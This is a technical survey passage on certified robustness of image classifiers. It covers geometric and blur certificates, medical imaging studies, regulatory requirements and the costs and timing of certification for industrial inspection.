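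Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, enclosed each pixel's curve between two straight lines. Their program, DeepG, computes tight limits but is too slow for training, which needs new limits for every batch of images.

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2023) made certified training practical for rotation, scaling, shear and shifts by using cruder limits over much narrower ranges. Its verifier, FGV, computes only a lowest and a highest value for each pixel. The positions and blending weights depend on the angle and the image size but not on the picture's content, so FGV computes them once and reuses them for a whole batch. It also skips the weights that are zero, which are typically more than 99% of them.

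During training, the method picks a random angle θ for each batch and combines two losses:

L = κ · L(f(x_θ), y) + (1 − κ) · L_IBP over all angles from θ − ν to θ + ν

Here x_θ is the image rotated by θ, and ν is small. SABR also trains on a small box but places it around an attacked image, whereas this method relies on random angles to cover the whole range over time. After training, FGV divides the full range into narrow pieces and must certify each one. For rotations of up to 10° either way on CIFAR-10, a later test used 100,000 pieces per image.

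Yang and colleagues used certified training on one A100 to produce a CIFAR-10 network for this range. It reached 80.5% standard accuracy and 63.2% certified accuracy, and checking took about half a second per image. The older approach used DeepG to check an adversarially trained network with 71.2% standard accuracy, and it certified 65% of the first 100 test images. The new network also reached 65% on those images, and its standard accuracy was about nine points higher.

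### Super-DeepG

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a program that computes DeepG's straight-line bounds fast enough for routine use. It was developed by researchers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. The program handles a narrow range of angles in three steps.

1. It rotates the image by a few sample angles and finds, for each pixel, the closest line that stays below all the sampled values. DeepG runs an optimisation program for this. Cohen and colleagues proved that the best line always touches at least one sample, so Super-DeepG tries each sample in turn with a simple formula, for all pixels at once on a GPU.
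2. It lowers the line to allow for dips between the samples. If the gap between curve and line changes by at most L per degree, then within a piece of width w it can't fall more than L × w/2 below its value in the middle. With L = 0.5 and a range of 1° in 250 pieces, that is 0.001, or a quarter of a grey level.
3. It finds an upper line in the same way and passes both lines to CROWN, which carries them through the network.

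The table gives results on a V100, an older data-centre card. The networks had adversarial training but no certified training, and each row covers 100 test images.

| Dataset | Change | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 0.40 s |
| MNIST | shift up to 1 pixel | 99% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 1.90 s |
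| CIFAR-10 | scaling up to 1% | 79% | 75% | 0.20 s |
| CIFAR-10 | shear up to 2% | 72% | 69% | 0.18 s |

The rotation results cover changes that matter in practice. For example, *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) simulates a misaligned scanner detector with rotations of 1.5° to 4°. The scaling and shear results are less impressive than they look because they cover tiny changes. Scaling a 32-pixel image by 1% moves its edge by 0.16 of a pixel, and a 2% shear moves the top row by about a third of a pixel. By comparison, a 10° rotation moves the edge by nearly three pixels.

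Cohen and colleagues report that Super-DeepG is up to 526 times faster than DeepG, but they ran Super-DeepG on a GPU and DeepG on a CPU. Their DeepG times are also unusually long. They measured 2,390 seconds per image for the CIFAR-10 rotation, whereas Yang and colleagues got the same 65% from DeepG in 78 seconds, possibly with coarser settings. Super-DeepG is about 40 times faster than that 78-second run, which is still enough to make an overnight test short.

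The program in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) encloses the curves more closely than either version of DeepG. On MNIST, with rotations split into 6° pieces, it certified 91% of images and took 28.3 seconds per image, while Super-DeepG certified 86% and took 1.14 seconds. Super-DeepG is fast enough to use narrower pieces, and with 1° pieces it certified 98%.

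The right verifier depends on how a team trained its network. On the CIFAR-10 network from Yang and colleagues, FGV and Super-DeepG both certified about 63% of images in about a second each. On the adversarially trained network, FGV certified at most 23%, even at 443 seconds per image. Super-DeepG is therefore the better choice for an existing network, though larger images are still hard to certify. On a TinyImageNet network without geometric training, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°, at 3.7 seconds each.

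### Why fewer parameters can mean a smaller gap

A per-pixel set for a CIFAR-10 image is a box with 3,072 dimensions, and the network must classify every image in it correctly. A blur or rotation traces only a curve through the same space, so the network has far fewer images to get right, and the curves of two different classes are much less likely to meet. The verifier can also cut a curve into short pieces and check each one. Much of the accuracy loss in certified training comes from training the network to have tight bounds, so the network can be more accurate when the verifier doesn't need that training to handle the set.

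The clearest evidence comes from networks that had no certified training. For the CIFAR-10 networks in the Super-DeepG table, certified accuracy is only three to nine points below standard accuracy, and the ResNet18 was still certified on 42 of 50 images under a full three-pixel horizontal blur.

With interval bounds in the training loss, the advantage is less certain. Yang and colleagues trained CNN7 on TinyImageNet for three geometric changes and quoted an earlier result for the same network with pixel noise:

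| Perturbation set | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shear up to 2% | 27.3% | 18.7% | 8.6 |
| Scaling up to 2% | 26.1% | 15.2% | 10.9 |
| Rotation up to 5° | 26.0% | 13.1% | 12.9 |
| Pixel noise, 1/255 | 21.6% | 12.7% | 8.9 |

Both accuracies are higher for every geometric change than for pixel noise, but the gap between the two accuracies is smaller only for shear. The pixel-noise result dates from 2020, and AD-CERT now beats all three geometric results on both accuracies at the same radius. Accurate certified networks are easier to obtain when there are few parameters, but a good training method evidently matters at least as much.

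### Effects that the certificates leave out

A certificate for blur and another for brightness don't cover a picture that is both blurred and darker. Combinations are also harder to certify. When a blur of strength z is combined with a contrast change α, the pixels depend on the product α × z, and the simple linear layer no longer describes them exactly. Splitting the parameter ranges also takes much more computation, since 100 pieces for each of four parameters make 100 million combinations. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness together, with a rotation of only 1° and a brightness change of a quarter of a grey level. Certified accuracy was 42.3%, about 21 points lower than for a rotation of 10° alone.

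Some effects, such as raindrops and smears on a lens, have no usable formula because they can take any shape and sit anywhere. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulates fog by blending the photograph with a random pattern of haze. For one fixed pattern, the pixels depend linearly on the opacity, so the method of Brückner and Lomuscio would apply directly, but the pattern of real fog varies.

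Even for motion blur, the formula only approximates what a real camera does. At a strength of 0.5, a nine-pixel kernel blends the sharp picture equally with a nine-pixel smear, whereas a camera that moves half as far produces a shorter smear with no sharp picture in it. A certificate for nine-pixel blur therefore does not cover five-pixel blur, and each length and direction needs its own. A shake at 20°, or one that follows a curve, can fall outside all of them.

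These kernels also blur the whole picture equally. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) describes how moving objects and camera motion blur some regions more than others and in different directions. In *BOCCHI*, Chen (2026) collected 633 real photographs with local motion blur because common synthetic data did not reflect real blur. A network certified for uniform blur could still misread a single fast-moving part of an otherwise sharp picture.

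The main obstacle to certifying the blurs used in driving simulations is the size of the network that processes the larger images. Kernel length matters less. The simulations use blurs of 15 to 34 pixels, compared with at most nine in the certified tests, but nine pixels is over a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, while 34 pixels is about 3% of the width of a 1,080-pixel-wide photograph. A longer kernel also still has only one parameter.

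Cullen, Montague and colleagues, in *Position*, warn that users may expect too much from "guaranteed" robustness, and a label such as "certified against motion blur" invites exactly that mistake. A team can test how well the formula fits by photographing the same object with and without camera shake and comparing the blurred photograph with the closest kernel. If no pixel differs by more than a few grey levels, the team could add pixel noise of that radius to the perturbation set:

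x′ = (A·z + B) applied to x, plus noise of at most ε in each pixel

This set is still linear in its unknowns, so existing verifiers can handle it in principle. But the noise brings back one unknown for every pixel value, which restores much of the difficulty that the single blur parameter had removed.

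## Medical imaging

Researchers have barely tested certified training on medical images. Most published certified results for such images come from randomized smoothing, and some methods described as "certification" do not provide a proof. There appears to be no published result for a network trained with interval bounds on X-rays, scans or tissue images, and the benchmark by Mao and colleagues includes none. A hospital therefore has to judge certified training largely from evidence about other methods.

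### HyCAS on X-rays and skin lesions

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive results for medical classification. Its method, HyCAS, replaces each convolution in a standard network with three parallel branches. It rescales the weights in each branch to limit how much they can amplify a change in the input, and it adds fresh random noise inside the network on every pass. Dhar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 modified this way on medical images with Gaussian noise. The training loss contains no worst-case bound, so HyCAS is closer to randomized smoothing with a purpose-built network than to IBP or SABR.

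The table compares it with plain smoothing. Radii are Euclidean, and σ is the strength of the noise.

| Dataset | Method | σ | Standard accuracy | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Chest X-ray | plain smoothing | 0.25 | 77.4% | 43.5% |
| NIH Chest X-ray | HyCAS | 0.25 | 81.6% | 61.9% |
| HAM10000, skin lesions | plain smoothing | 0.25 | 94.6% | 53.2% |
| HAM10000, skin lesions | HyCAS | 0.25 | 97.2% | 60.5% |
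| EyePACS, photographs of the retina | HyCAS | 0.5 | 82.6% | 53.2% |
| NCT-CRC-HE-100K, bowel tissue | HyCAS | 0.5 | 92.3% | 63.4% |

Dhar and colleagues don't give the size of the medical images. If the images entered the network at 224 by 224 pixels in colour, the size used for the timing tests, a radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness to a change of only a third of a grey level in every pixel.

About two thirds of the images in HAM10000 show ordinary moles. On images with the same mix, a program that labeled every image "mole" would have a certified accuracy of about 67%, higher than the 60.5% that HyCAS reaches on skin images.

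Some of the published figures at radius 1.0 can't be right. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, plain smoothing cannot certify any radius above about 0.95, but the paper reports that it certifies 15.7% of the X-rays and 10.5% of the skin images at 1.0. The figures at 0.5 don't have this problem.

The certification procedure also has a flaw. For each image, it computes one radius from smoothing and another from the network's margin and Lipschitz constant, then returns the label with the larger radius. Suppose the smoothing vote gives "benign" with radius 0.5 and the margin method gives "malignant" with radius 0.4. The procedure returns "benign". After a change of length 0.2, the vote is still "benign", but its radius may have fallen to 0.3 while the other has risen to 0.45. The procedure now returns "malignant", although the change was within the certified radius of 0.5. Each certificate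 is valid only for its own classifier, so a hospital would have to choose one classifier in advance and use it for every image.

Dhar and colleagues trained separate networks to withstand attacks. On the chest X-rays, such a network reached 89.5% standard accuracy and 86.9% under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. On the skin images, it reached 74.6% and 65.8%. The attack seems to have been computed against one draw of the network's internal noise and tested against another, which makes it weaker than an attack that averages over many draws. Dhar and colleagues mention that averaging attacks have broken earlier randomised defences. *Does a Hybrid Space-Aware Randomized Defense Improve Empirical and Certified Adversarial Robustness?* describes a related method that randomises the weights as well, and reports gains of up to 9.6% in certified robustness over earlier defences on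 a group of datasets that includes the same X-rays and skin lesions.

### Certified outlines of organs

Many medical systems outline an organ or a tumour by assigning a class to every pixel, a task called segmentation. In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) certified such outlines without training anything for robustness. They added noise to each image, removed most of it with a diffusion model that others had trained on everyday photographs, and passed the result to an ordinary segmentation network. They repeated this 100 times and took a separate vote on each pixel's class.

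A 512 by 512 X-ray requires 262,144 of these votes, one per pixel, so some would pass by luck if each had its own 0.1% chance of error. The method corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence for each pixel. At the strictest step, about 97 of the 100 copies have to agree. The program abstains on pixels that fail the test.

The measure of success is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. A score of 1 means a perfect match. These are the results for the best of three networks on JSRT, a set of 247 chest X-rays:

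| Structure | No noise, no certificate | Radius 0.17 | Radius 0.34 | Radius 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Heart | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Clavicles | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

Heavy noise hides thin bones but leaves large organs visible. The certified score also excludes pixels on which the program abstains. Laousy and colleagues saw these areas grow around the clavicles, so the drop there is probably worse than the table shows. For skin lesions in images of 384 by 512 pixels, the certified score fell only from 0.85 to 0.77 over the same radii.

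Changing every pixel of a greyscale X-ray of this size by one grey level produces a change with a Euclidean length of 512/255, or about 2. The three radii therefore guarantee robustness to changes of between a twelfth and a third of a grey level in every pixel. These guarantees are small, but the method suits an organisation with little computing power because it works with downloaded models.

### Confidence scores and sampled guarantees

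Doctors may use a model's confidence score to decide which patient to examine first, and an attack can distort this score without changing the label. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to limit the damage. They look at calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 90% confident on each of 100 X-rays, about 90 of the predictions are right. Their method groups predictions by confidence and calculates a limit for each group:

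error under attack ≤ measured calibration error + sampling allowance + L × R

R is the Euclidean radius, set to 0.1 in the tests, and L is an estimate of how fast the confidence can change. The method needs no retraining. Fillioux and colleagues tested it on 11 tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, with three vision transformers and a ResNet-18.

The limit is an estimate rather than a certificate because L comes from the slope of the confidence at each image, and the confidence may be almost flat there but fall steeply a short distance away. The sampling allowance, about 0.096 for a group of 200 images, covers only the random variation from drawing those images. An attack that flipped every label in the group could lower the group's accuracy by far more.

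The limit held for 90% to 99% of the groups when training and test images were alike. However, the limit was usually 0.3 to 0.6 from the actual error on a scale from 0 to 1, so it often could not rule out a model that is 90% confident but right only half the time. On three organ datasets whose training and test images differ, the limit held for only 23% to 57% of the ResNet-18 groups. Fillioux and colleagues call the work an exploratory first step, which seems fair.

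*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), which describes a general verification program, reports that exact verification fails on large segmentation networks for lung X-rays. The program instead samples altered images and calculates a region that should contain nearly all of the network's outputs. In one non-medical test, it guaranteed with 99.9% confidence that the output for a new, randomly altered image would fall in the region with a probability of at least 99.9%. This is useful against random noise, but an attacker can search for the rare alterations that push the output outside the region.

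| Study | Medical images | Training | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhar and colleagues | X-rays, skin, retina, tissue | new network, trained with noise | probabilistic certificate, if one procedure is fixed |
| Laousy and colleagues | X-rays, skin, colonoscopy | existing kinds of network, none for robustness | probabilistic certificate for each pixel |
| Fillioux and colleagues | 11 MedMNIST tasks | none for robustness | estimate |
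| Tumlin and colleagues | lung X-rays | none for robustness | covers random alterations only |

### An experiment that would fit on one GPU

A small team could test interval-based training on medical images. PathMNIST, one of the MedMNIST tasks, has 89,996 training images of bowel tissue in nine classes, at a standard size of 28 by 28 pixels. It has 1.8 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, each with about three quarters of the pixels. If training time grows in proportion to the total number of pixels, the SABR run that took 238 minutes on an RTX 3090 would take about five and a half hours. The result would show whether the training reduces accuracy on tissue images as it does on photographs, but it would not show what happens at clinical resolution, where memory becomes the obstacle.

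The small networks used in certified training may be less of a handicap in medicine than elsewhere. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* compared ordinary networks on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans, and found that a five-layer network was about as accurate as a ResNet-50 on unaltered images and withstood attacks better. The smaller network had no certificates, but current verifiers can handle networks of that depth.

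### Faint lesions

A medical finding may occupy a tiny part of the picture. Take a lesion that covers 10 by 10 pixels and is 12 grey levels darker than its surroundings. Removing it changes the image by a Euclidean length of

√100 × 12/255 = 0.47

By the overlap argument, no classifier can then correctly certify both the picture with the lesion and the picture without it at a radius of 0.235 or more. HyCAS can still certify 61.9% of chest X-rays at 0.5, because many findings are larger or darker than this one. But a team looking for small, faint lesions should calculate this distance for its own images before choosing a radius.

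Shrinking makes the problem worse. A lesion 10 pixels wide in a 2,000-pixel radiograph is about one pixel wide at 224 pixels.

### Certified sensitivity

In screening, few patients are ill, so certified accuracy mostly measures how a model treats healthy people. Two other figures are more informative. Certified sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the model labels as ill with a certificate. Certified specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it labels as healthy with a certificate. Suppose that a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill, and compares two models:

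| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, certified as healthy | 9,405 | 8,910 |
| Healthy, no certificate | 495 | 990 |
| Ill, certified as ill | 20 | 80 |
| Ill, no certificate | 30 | 15 |
| Ill, certified as healthy | 50 | 5 |
| Certified accuracy | 94.25% | 89.90% |
| Certified sensitivity | 20% | 80% |
| Certified specificity | 95% | 90% |

Model A's certified accuracy is more than four points higher than model B's, but it certifies 50 ill people as healthy, ten times as many as model B. Model B leaves 1,005 images for a radiologist to read, compared with 525 for model A. Most clinics would accept 480 extra readings to find 45 more ill patients. A model that labelled everyone healthy would have a certified accuracy of 99%, higher than either model's.

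Certified sensitivity limits how many illnesses someone could hide by altering the images, and certified specificity limits how many they could fake. If hiding is the greater danger, a team can add a positive constant to the score for "ill" before verification, without retraining the model. This raises the margin of every "ill" prediction by the same amount, so correct predictions can be certified for more ill patients but fewer healthy ones.

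Certified sensitivity is hard to measure precisely, because it depends only on the ill patients in the test set. If the verifier certifies 24 of 30 ill patients, the estimate is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 63% to 90%. Narrowing that range to five percentage points either side of the estimate takes about 250 ill patients. If one patient in a hundred is ill, a clinic would have to collect about 25,000 unselected images to find that many. The verifier doesn't have to check all of those images, since a random sample of the healthy patients is enough to estimate specificity. Le and Cao complain that much verification research, including work on medical imaging, reports no uncertainty. The omission matters more in medical imaging than on CIFAR-10 because there are so few positive cases.

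### Time limits

Radiologists often read an X-ray minutes or hours after it is taken, so the two minutes that randomized smoothing can take on a large photograph need not delay anyone. HyCAS is much slower. One pass at 224 by 224 pixels takes 68.3 milliseconds on a comparable GPU, compared with 4.62 for an ordinary ResNet-50. Running 100,000 passes one after another would take 1.9 hours per image, which allows 12 images a day. Batching would shorten this, but HyCAS would still need about 15 times as much arithmetic as the ResNet-50.

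Live ultrasound and endoscopy allow far less time per image. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, 2026) assumes ten images a second, or 100 milliseconds each. Its tests ran a small classifier, MobileNetV2, on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a compact computer for embedded devices. The tests timed only predictions, without certificates.

| Processor and load | Average | Slowest 1% take at least |
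|---|---|---|
| GPU, no other load | 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms |
| GPU, combined load | 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms |
| CPU, no other load | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| CPU, 25% processor load | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| CPU, combined load | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

The combined load included other programs, memory use, disk writes and wireless connections. The CPU's answers stayed correct, so an accuracy test would not have caught the delay. Even at 25% load, some images missed the deadline, although the average processing time was a third of the time limit. The two versions also used different software and number formats, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the processor.

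On the GPU, interval bounds would probably fit in the time available, since a prediction and its check might together take about 32 milliseconds. Randomized smoothing would not fit if the copies ran one at a time, because there is time for only nine passes, and at the usual 99.9% confidence even a unanimous vote needs at least ten copies to prove any radius. Processing the copies together might relax this limit. Branch and bound is far too slow. A device for live images therefore needs a network trained for bounds that are quick to compute or one with a known Lipschitz constant, and these two approaches have the least medical evidence.

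Exact proofs for moving or three-dimensional images are at an earlier stage. Tumlin and colleagues certified seven of ten videos of handwritten digits, taking an average of about 36 seconds per video on a computer with an RTX 5090. Each video had only four frames, while a CT scan can have hundreds of slices.

### Whether small perturbations are the main risk

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that worst-case image changes represent clinical use poorly. They prefer to measure how often a prediction stays correct under random, realistic changes. On PathMNIST, a ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of clean images correctly, but scored 66.03% on this measure for defocus and 40.20% for motion blur. A ResNet-50 scored only slightly higher for motion blur, at 40.74%. Adversarial training may not fix this, since an adversarially trained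 classifier in *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations* did poorly on images with common kinds of damage.

Changes of scanner, site and population are even further from what a certificate covers. If a new scanner makes every pixel ten grey levels brighter, the change is five times the usual per-pixel radius of 2/255. On a 512 by 512 X-ray, its Euclidean length is about 20, or 30 times the largest radius that Laousy and colleagues certified. A verifier could still cover this brightness change with a single parameter, because it follows a simple formula. But no perturbation set around one image describes the difference between age groups, because a patient from a different age group is not an altered version of anyone in the training set.

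Certificates remain valid when a hospital replaces a scanner, since each one concerns the image that has just arrived. The error rate among certified predictions may change, however, so the hospital must measure it again on the new scanner. The abstention rate may give an early warning, because staff can track it without knowing the correct diagnoses, but it would not reveal a model that is confidently wrong.

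Those who certify medical models argue that the stakes justify a guarantee. Laousy and colleagues point out that segmentation models already have market approval and are in clinical use, and that stronger attacks keep breaking defences that rest on testing alone. Dhar and colleagues make a similar case. The argument is sound, because only a proof rules out an attack that nobody has tried, but it doesn't show that attacks are common in hospitals. Swami cites a 2025 study of 950 AI devices cleared in the United States, which found 182 recalls involving 60 of them. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, which looks more like ordinary failure than sabotage, although a recall notice might not identify an attack.

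Most hospitals should therefore first test models on images from their own patients and scanners. The case for certificates is stronger when images come from outside the hospital and the sender could gain from a particular diagnosis, as in an insurance dispute.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the main document is the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI-enabled device software (docket FDA-2024-D-4488). The agency published a draft in January 2025, and Swami still cited it as a draft in April 2026. Swami reads it as requiring manufacturers to assess robustness under foreseeable conditions of use, but FDA guidance makes recommendations and does not bind manufacturers as a regulation does. The draft does not call for a mathematical proof of robustness or specify what credit one would earn.

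The European Union's AI Act is binding, and Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the threats that developers must address where appropriate, and it allows them to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans. Sending uncertified images to a radiologist could be part of such a plan. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device. Under the 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, these requirements apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

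Article 15 doesn't require a certificate either, or state that one is sufficient. A manufacturer could submit certified sensitivity as evidence of resistance to altered images, but it would have to explain why the chosen radius matters for patients, which would be difficult for a radius of a third of a grey level per pixel.

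## Industrial inspection

A factory can justify a perturbation set more easily than a hospital can. On a production line, the camera is fixed, engineers choose the lighting, and the classifier often has only a few classes. The team can measure the remaining variation by photographing the same part many times.

Suppose a team photographs one sound casting 1,000 times over several shifts. It finds that the brightness of the lamp drifts by up to 3% and that sensor noise moves each pixel by up to two grey levels. The perturbation set is then

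x′ = (1 + g) · x + n, with |g| ≤ 0.03 and |nᵢ| ≤ 2/255

The lamp can change a pixel with a value of 200 by six grey levels, and noise can change it by two. If the perturbation set treats every pixel separately, it needs a radius of 8/255 to cover both, and at that radius certified networks on CIFAR-10 classify only about half of the unaltered images correctly. If the set instead represents the lamp's brightness as a single unknown shared by all pixels, the radius for each pixel only has to cover the noise and can stay at 2/255.

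Unlike blur, a brightness change is also reversible. If the team widens the limits slightly, to 3.1% and 2.1 grey levels, the set around the arriving image always contains the picture under standard lighting, as long as no pixel is fully white or black. A certificate therefore works at run time. A grey reference tile in the corner of each photograph would let the software check the brightness assumption for every part.

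Some inspection datasets are small enough for one GPU. *TinyDefectNet* (2021) describes NEU-DET as a set of 1,800 greyscale photographs of steel surfaces, each 200 by 200 pixels, with 300 for each of six kinds of defect. The usual 1,440 training images contain about 12% more pixels than the CIFAR-10 training set, so a SABR run with the same number of epochs should take about four and a half hours on an RTX 3090. CNN7 would need 655 million weights in its first fully connected layer, which would take up about 10 GB of memory with the Adam optimiser. That fits on the card, but 1,440 images are very few for learning so many weights, so a team would do better to shrink the layer.

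### Faint defects, rare defects and pre-trained detectors

The certified radius has to stay below half the contrast of the faintest defect. Rare defects make a network hard to train and even harder to test. NEU-DET has 60 test images per defect type, so even a network that gets all 60 right could have a true error rate of up to about 5% on that type. The dataset also has no images of defect-free steel, so it can be used to test whether a network classifies defects correctly, but not whether it misses them.

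Because defects are rare, many inspection systems are anomaly detectors, which learn only from images of parts without defects. The detector scores how unusual each new image looks and flags the part if the score passes a threshold. Many of the most accurate detectors compute this score from the features of a large pre-trained network. Certified training doesn't produce such networks, and its usual loss needs labelled examples of every class.

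Ordinary defect classifiers often start from pre-trained networks too. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, trained four such classifiers on NEU-DET, tested them on degraded images and built a system that routes predictions to human review according to confidence. They call the system "robustness-aware" and state that the term is not a guarantee.

### A certified anomaly detector

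Certified results for inspection images appear to be scarce. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024) report the clearest in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*. They first attacked existing detectors, changing each pixel by at most 2/255 to raise the anomaly scores of sound parts and lower those of defective ones. They measured the AUC, the chance that a random defective part scores higher than a random sound one, which is 50% for guessing.

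The table shows average AUCs for two existing detectors and for AdvRAD, which Cao and colleagues built. MVTec AD covers 15 kinds of object and surface. The circuit boards are four types from the VisA dataset.

| Detector | MVTec AD | MVTec AD, attacked | Circuit boards | Circuit boards, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastFlow | 98.5% | 2.3% | 90.3% | 0.0% |
| CFA | 99.2% | 0.2% | 95.1% | 1.4% |
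| AdvRAD | 93.9% | 81.1% | 98.5% | 94.2% |

At an AUC of zero, every attacked defective part scores below every attacked good one. At any threshold, the detector misses all the defective parts, rejects all the good ones, or both.

The standard defences worked badly. Adversarial training can use only images of sound parts, because the detector is trained without examples of defects. With this defence, CFA had an AUC of 26.4% under attack on a third dataset, BTAD. Another defence adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model before detection, but this removes scratches along with the attack. At the best setting on MVTec AD, the AUC under attack was only 53.2%, and the AUC on unaltered images fell to 78.7%.

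AdvRAD uses this erasure to detect defects. Its diffusion model is trained only on defect-free parts, so when it adds noise to an image of a scratched surface and then removes the noise, it also removes the scratch. The difference between the original and repaired images gives the anomaly score. An attack can still lower this score, and detection remains weak in some categories. On pills, the AUC fell from 94.4% to 39.0%. A stronger attack that averages over the detector's random noise also cut the average AUC on VisA from 81.3% to 73.9%.

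To get certificates, Cao and colleagues applied randomized smoothing, which permits "arbitrarily large neural networks", as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) puts it. They report a certified AUC, a lower limit on the AUC under any change within a Euclidean radius:

| Category | σ = 0.125, radius 0 | σ = 0.125, radius 0.1 | σ = 0.25, radius 0 | σ = 0.25, radius 0.1 | σ = 0.25, radius 0.2 |
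|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 99.9% | 92.0% | 66.5% | 28.8% | 12.4% |
| Grid | 100% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Toothbrush | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 98.1% | 91.7% |
| Wood | 98.3% | 84.8% | 96.0% | 79.2% | 66.7% |

The heavier noise ruins the results for bottles, probably because it hides their defects. Cao and colleagues name this problem as the main limitation of smoothing for this task. With σ = 0.125, the certified AUC at radius 0.2 was zero in all four categories. This seems to be because there were too few noisy copies, not because the detector was weak. With 100 copies, the largest provable radius is about 1.5σ, or 0.19, and 1,000 copies would raise it to 0.31.

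These four categories are also among the six on which AdvRAD withstood attacks best, so results for cables or pills would probably be worse. The radius is small too. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.2 covers a change of about a ninth of a grey level in every value of a 256 by 256 colour image, or of six grey levels in a 5 by 5 pixel spot.

The theorem behind the table has a flaw. Smoothing guarantees that most of the noisy copies stay on the same side of the threshold, but Cao and colleagues state the guarantee for the average score. If the threshold is 1, nine copies in ten score 1.1 and the tenth scores 0, the majority vote is "defective", but the average is 0.99 and the part passes. The published figures are therefore sound only where the vote and the average agree, and a factory should use the vote or the median score.

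### What the second look costs

The usefulness of a certificate on a production line depends on what happens to the parts without one. A line that makes five parts a second produces 18,000 an hour. If 80% of the images receive a certificate, 3,600 parts an hour need a second inspection.

For illustration, assume that an inspector needs four seconds per part and costs $30 an hour, so checking a part again costs 3.3 cents. Assume also that one part in 1,000 is defective, which means 18 defective parts an hour. The last three columns give the number of defects the network would have passed that inspectors must catch each hour to pay for their labour. This number depends on the cost of one missed defect.

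| Certified share | Second looks per hour | Inspectors | Labour per hour | Break-even at $5 a miss | At $50 | At $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,000 | 10 | $300 | 60 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 3,600 | 4 | $120 | 24 | 2.4 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 1,800 | 2 | $60 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| 95% | 900 | 1 | $30 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 99% | 180 | 0.2 | $6 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.006 |

With 80% certified and a cost of $5 per miss, the inspectors would have to catch 24 defects an hour for the second look to pay for itself, but the line produces only 18. At $50 per miss, the second look pays for itself if it catches 13% of all defects. At $1,000, it needs to catch only one defect every eight hours.

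Nobody seems to have published the share of parts certified on a real production line, and the benchmarks leave a wide range. If a line matched AD-CERT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, at most about 6,300 parts an hour would need a second look. If it matched MTL-IBP's certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.1, at most about 290 would.

The calculation so far leaves out the accuracy lost through certified training. Suppose an ordinary network misses 1% of the defective parts, or 0.18 an hour, and a certified one misses 5%, or 0.9 an hour. If two thirds of the certified network's misses have no certificate and the inspectors catch all of those, 0.3 an hour still get through. The factory would then pay $120 an hour and ship more defects than it would with the ordinary network. Certified training can be worthwhile only if altered images would fool the ordinary network often enough to reverse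 this result, for example because someone can tamper with the camera feed. Otherwise the factory can keep the more accurate network and send its least confident predictions to an inspector, as Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya do.

### Checks that fit a 200-millisecond cycle

One computer inspecting five parts a second has 200 milliseconds for each. The times below come from the experiments in earlier sections, which ran on different hardware, so they only indicate the scale.

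| Check | Time per image | Fits? |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz certificate, small network | about 8 ms per output | yes |
| Interval bounds, ResNet with 172,296 units | 17 ms | yes |
| CROWN-IBP, same network | 33 ms | yes |
| Linear bounds in every layer, same network | 2 s | no |
| Branch and bound on CNN7, 100-second limit | 7.5 s on average | no |
| Smoothing, 40 copies, ResNet-50 | about 185 ms | barely |
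| Smoothing, 100,000 copies, large photograph | about 2 minutes | no |

The Lipschitz figure is for the formally verified program by Tobler and colleagues. The 40 noisy copies can prove a radius of about σ if they all agree. A factory without a GPU can't use smoothing, because the network that Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya selected takes 60 milliseconds per pass on an ordinary processor. That leaves time for only three copies, and smoothing needs at least ten even when the vote is unanimous.

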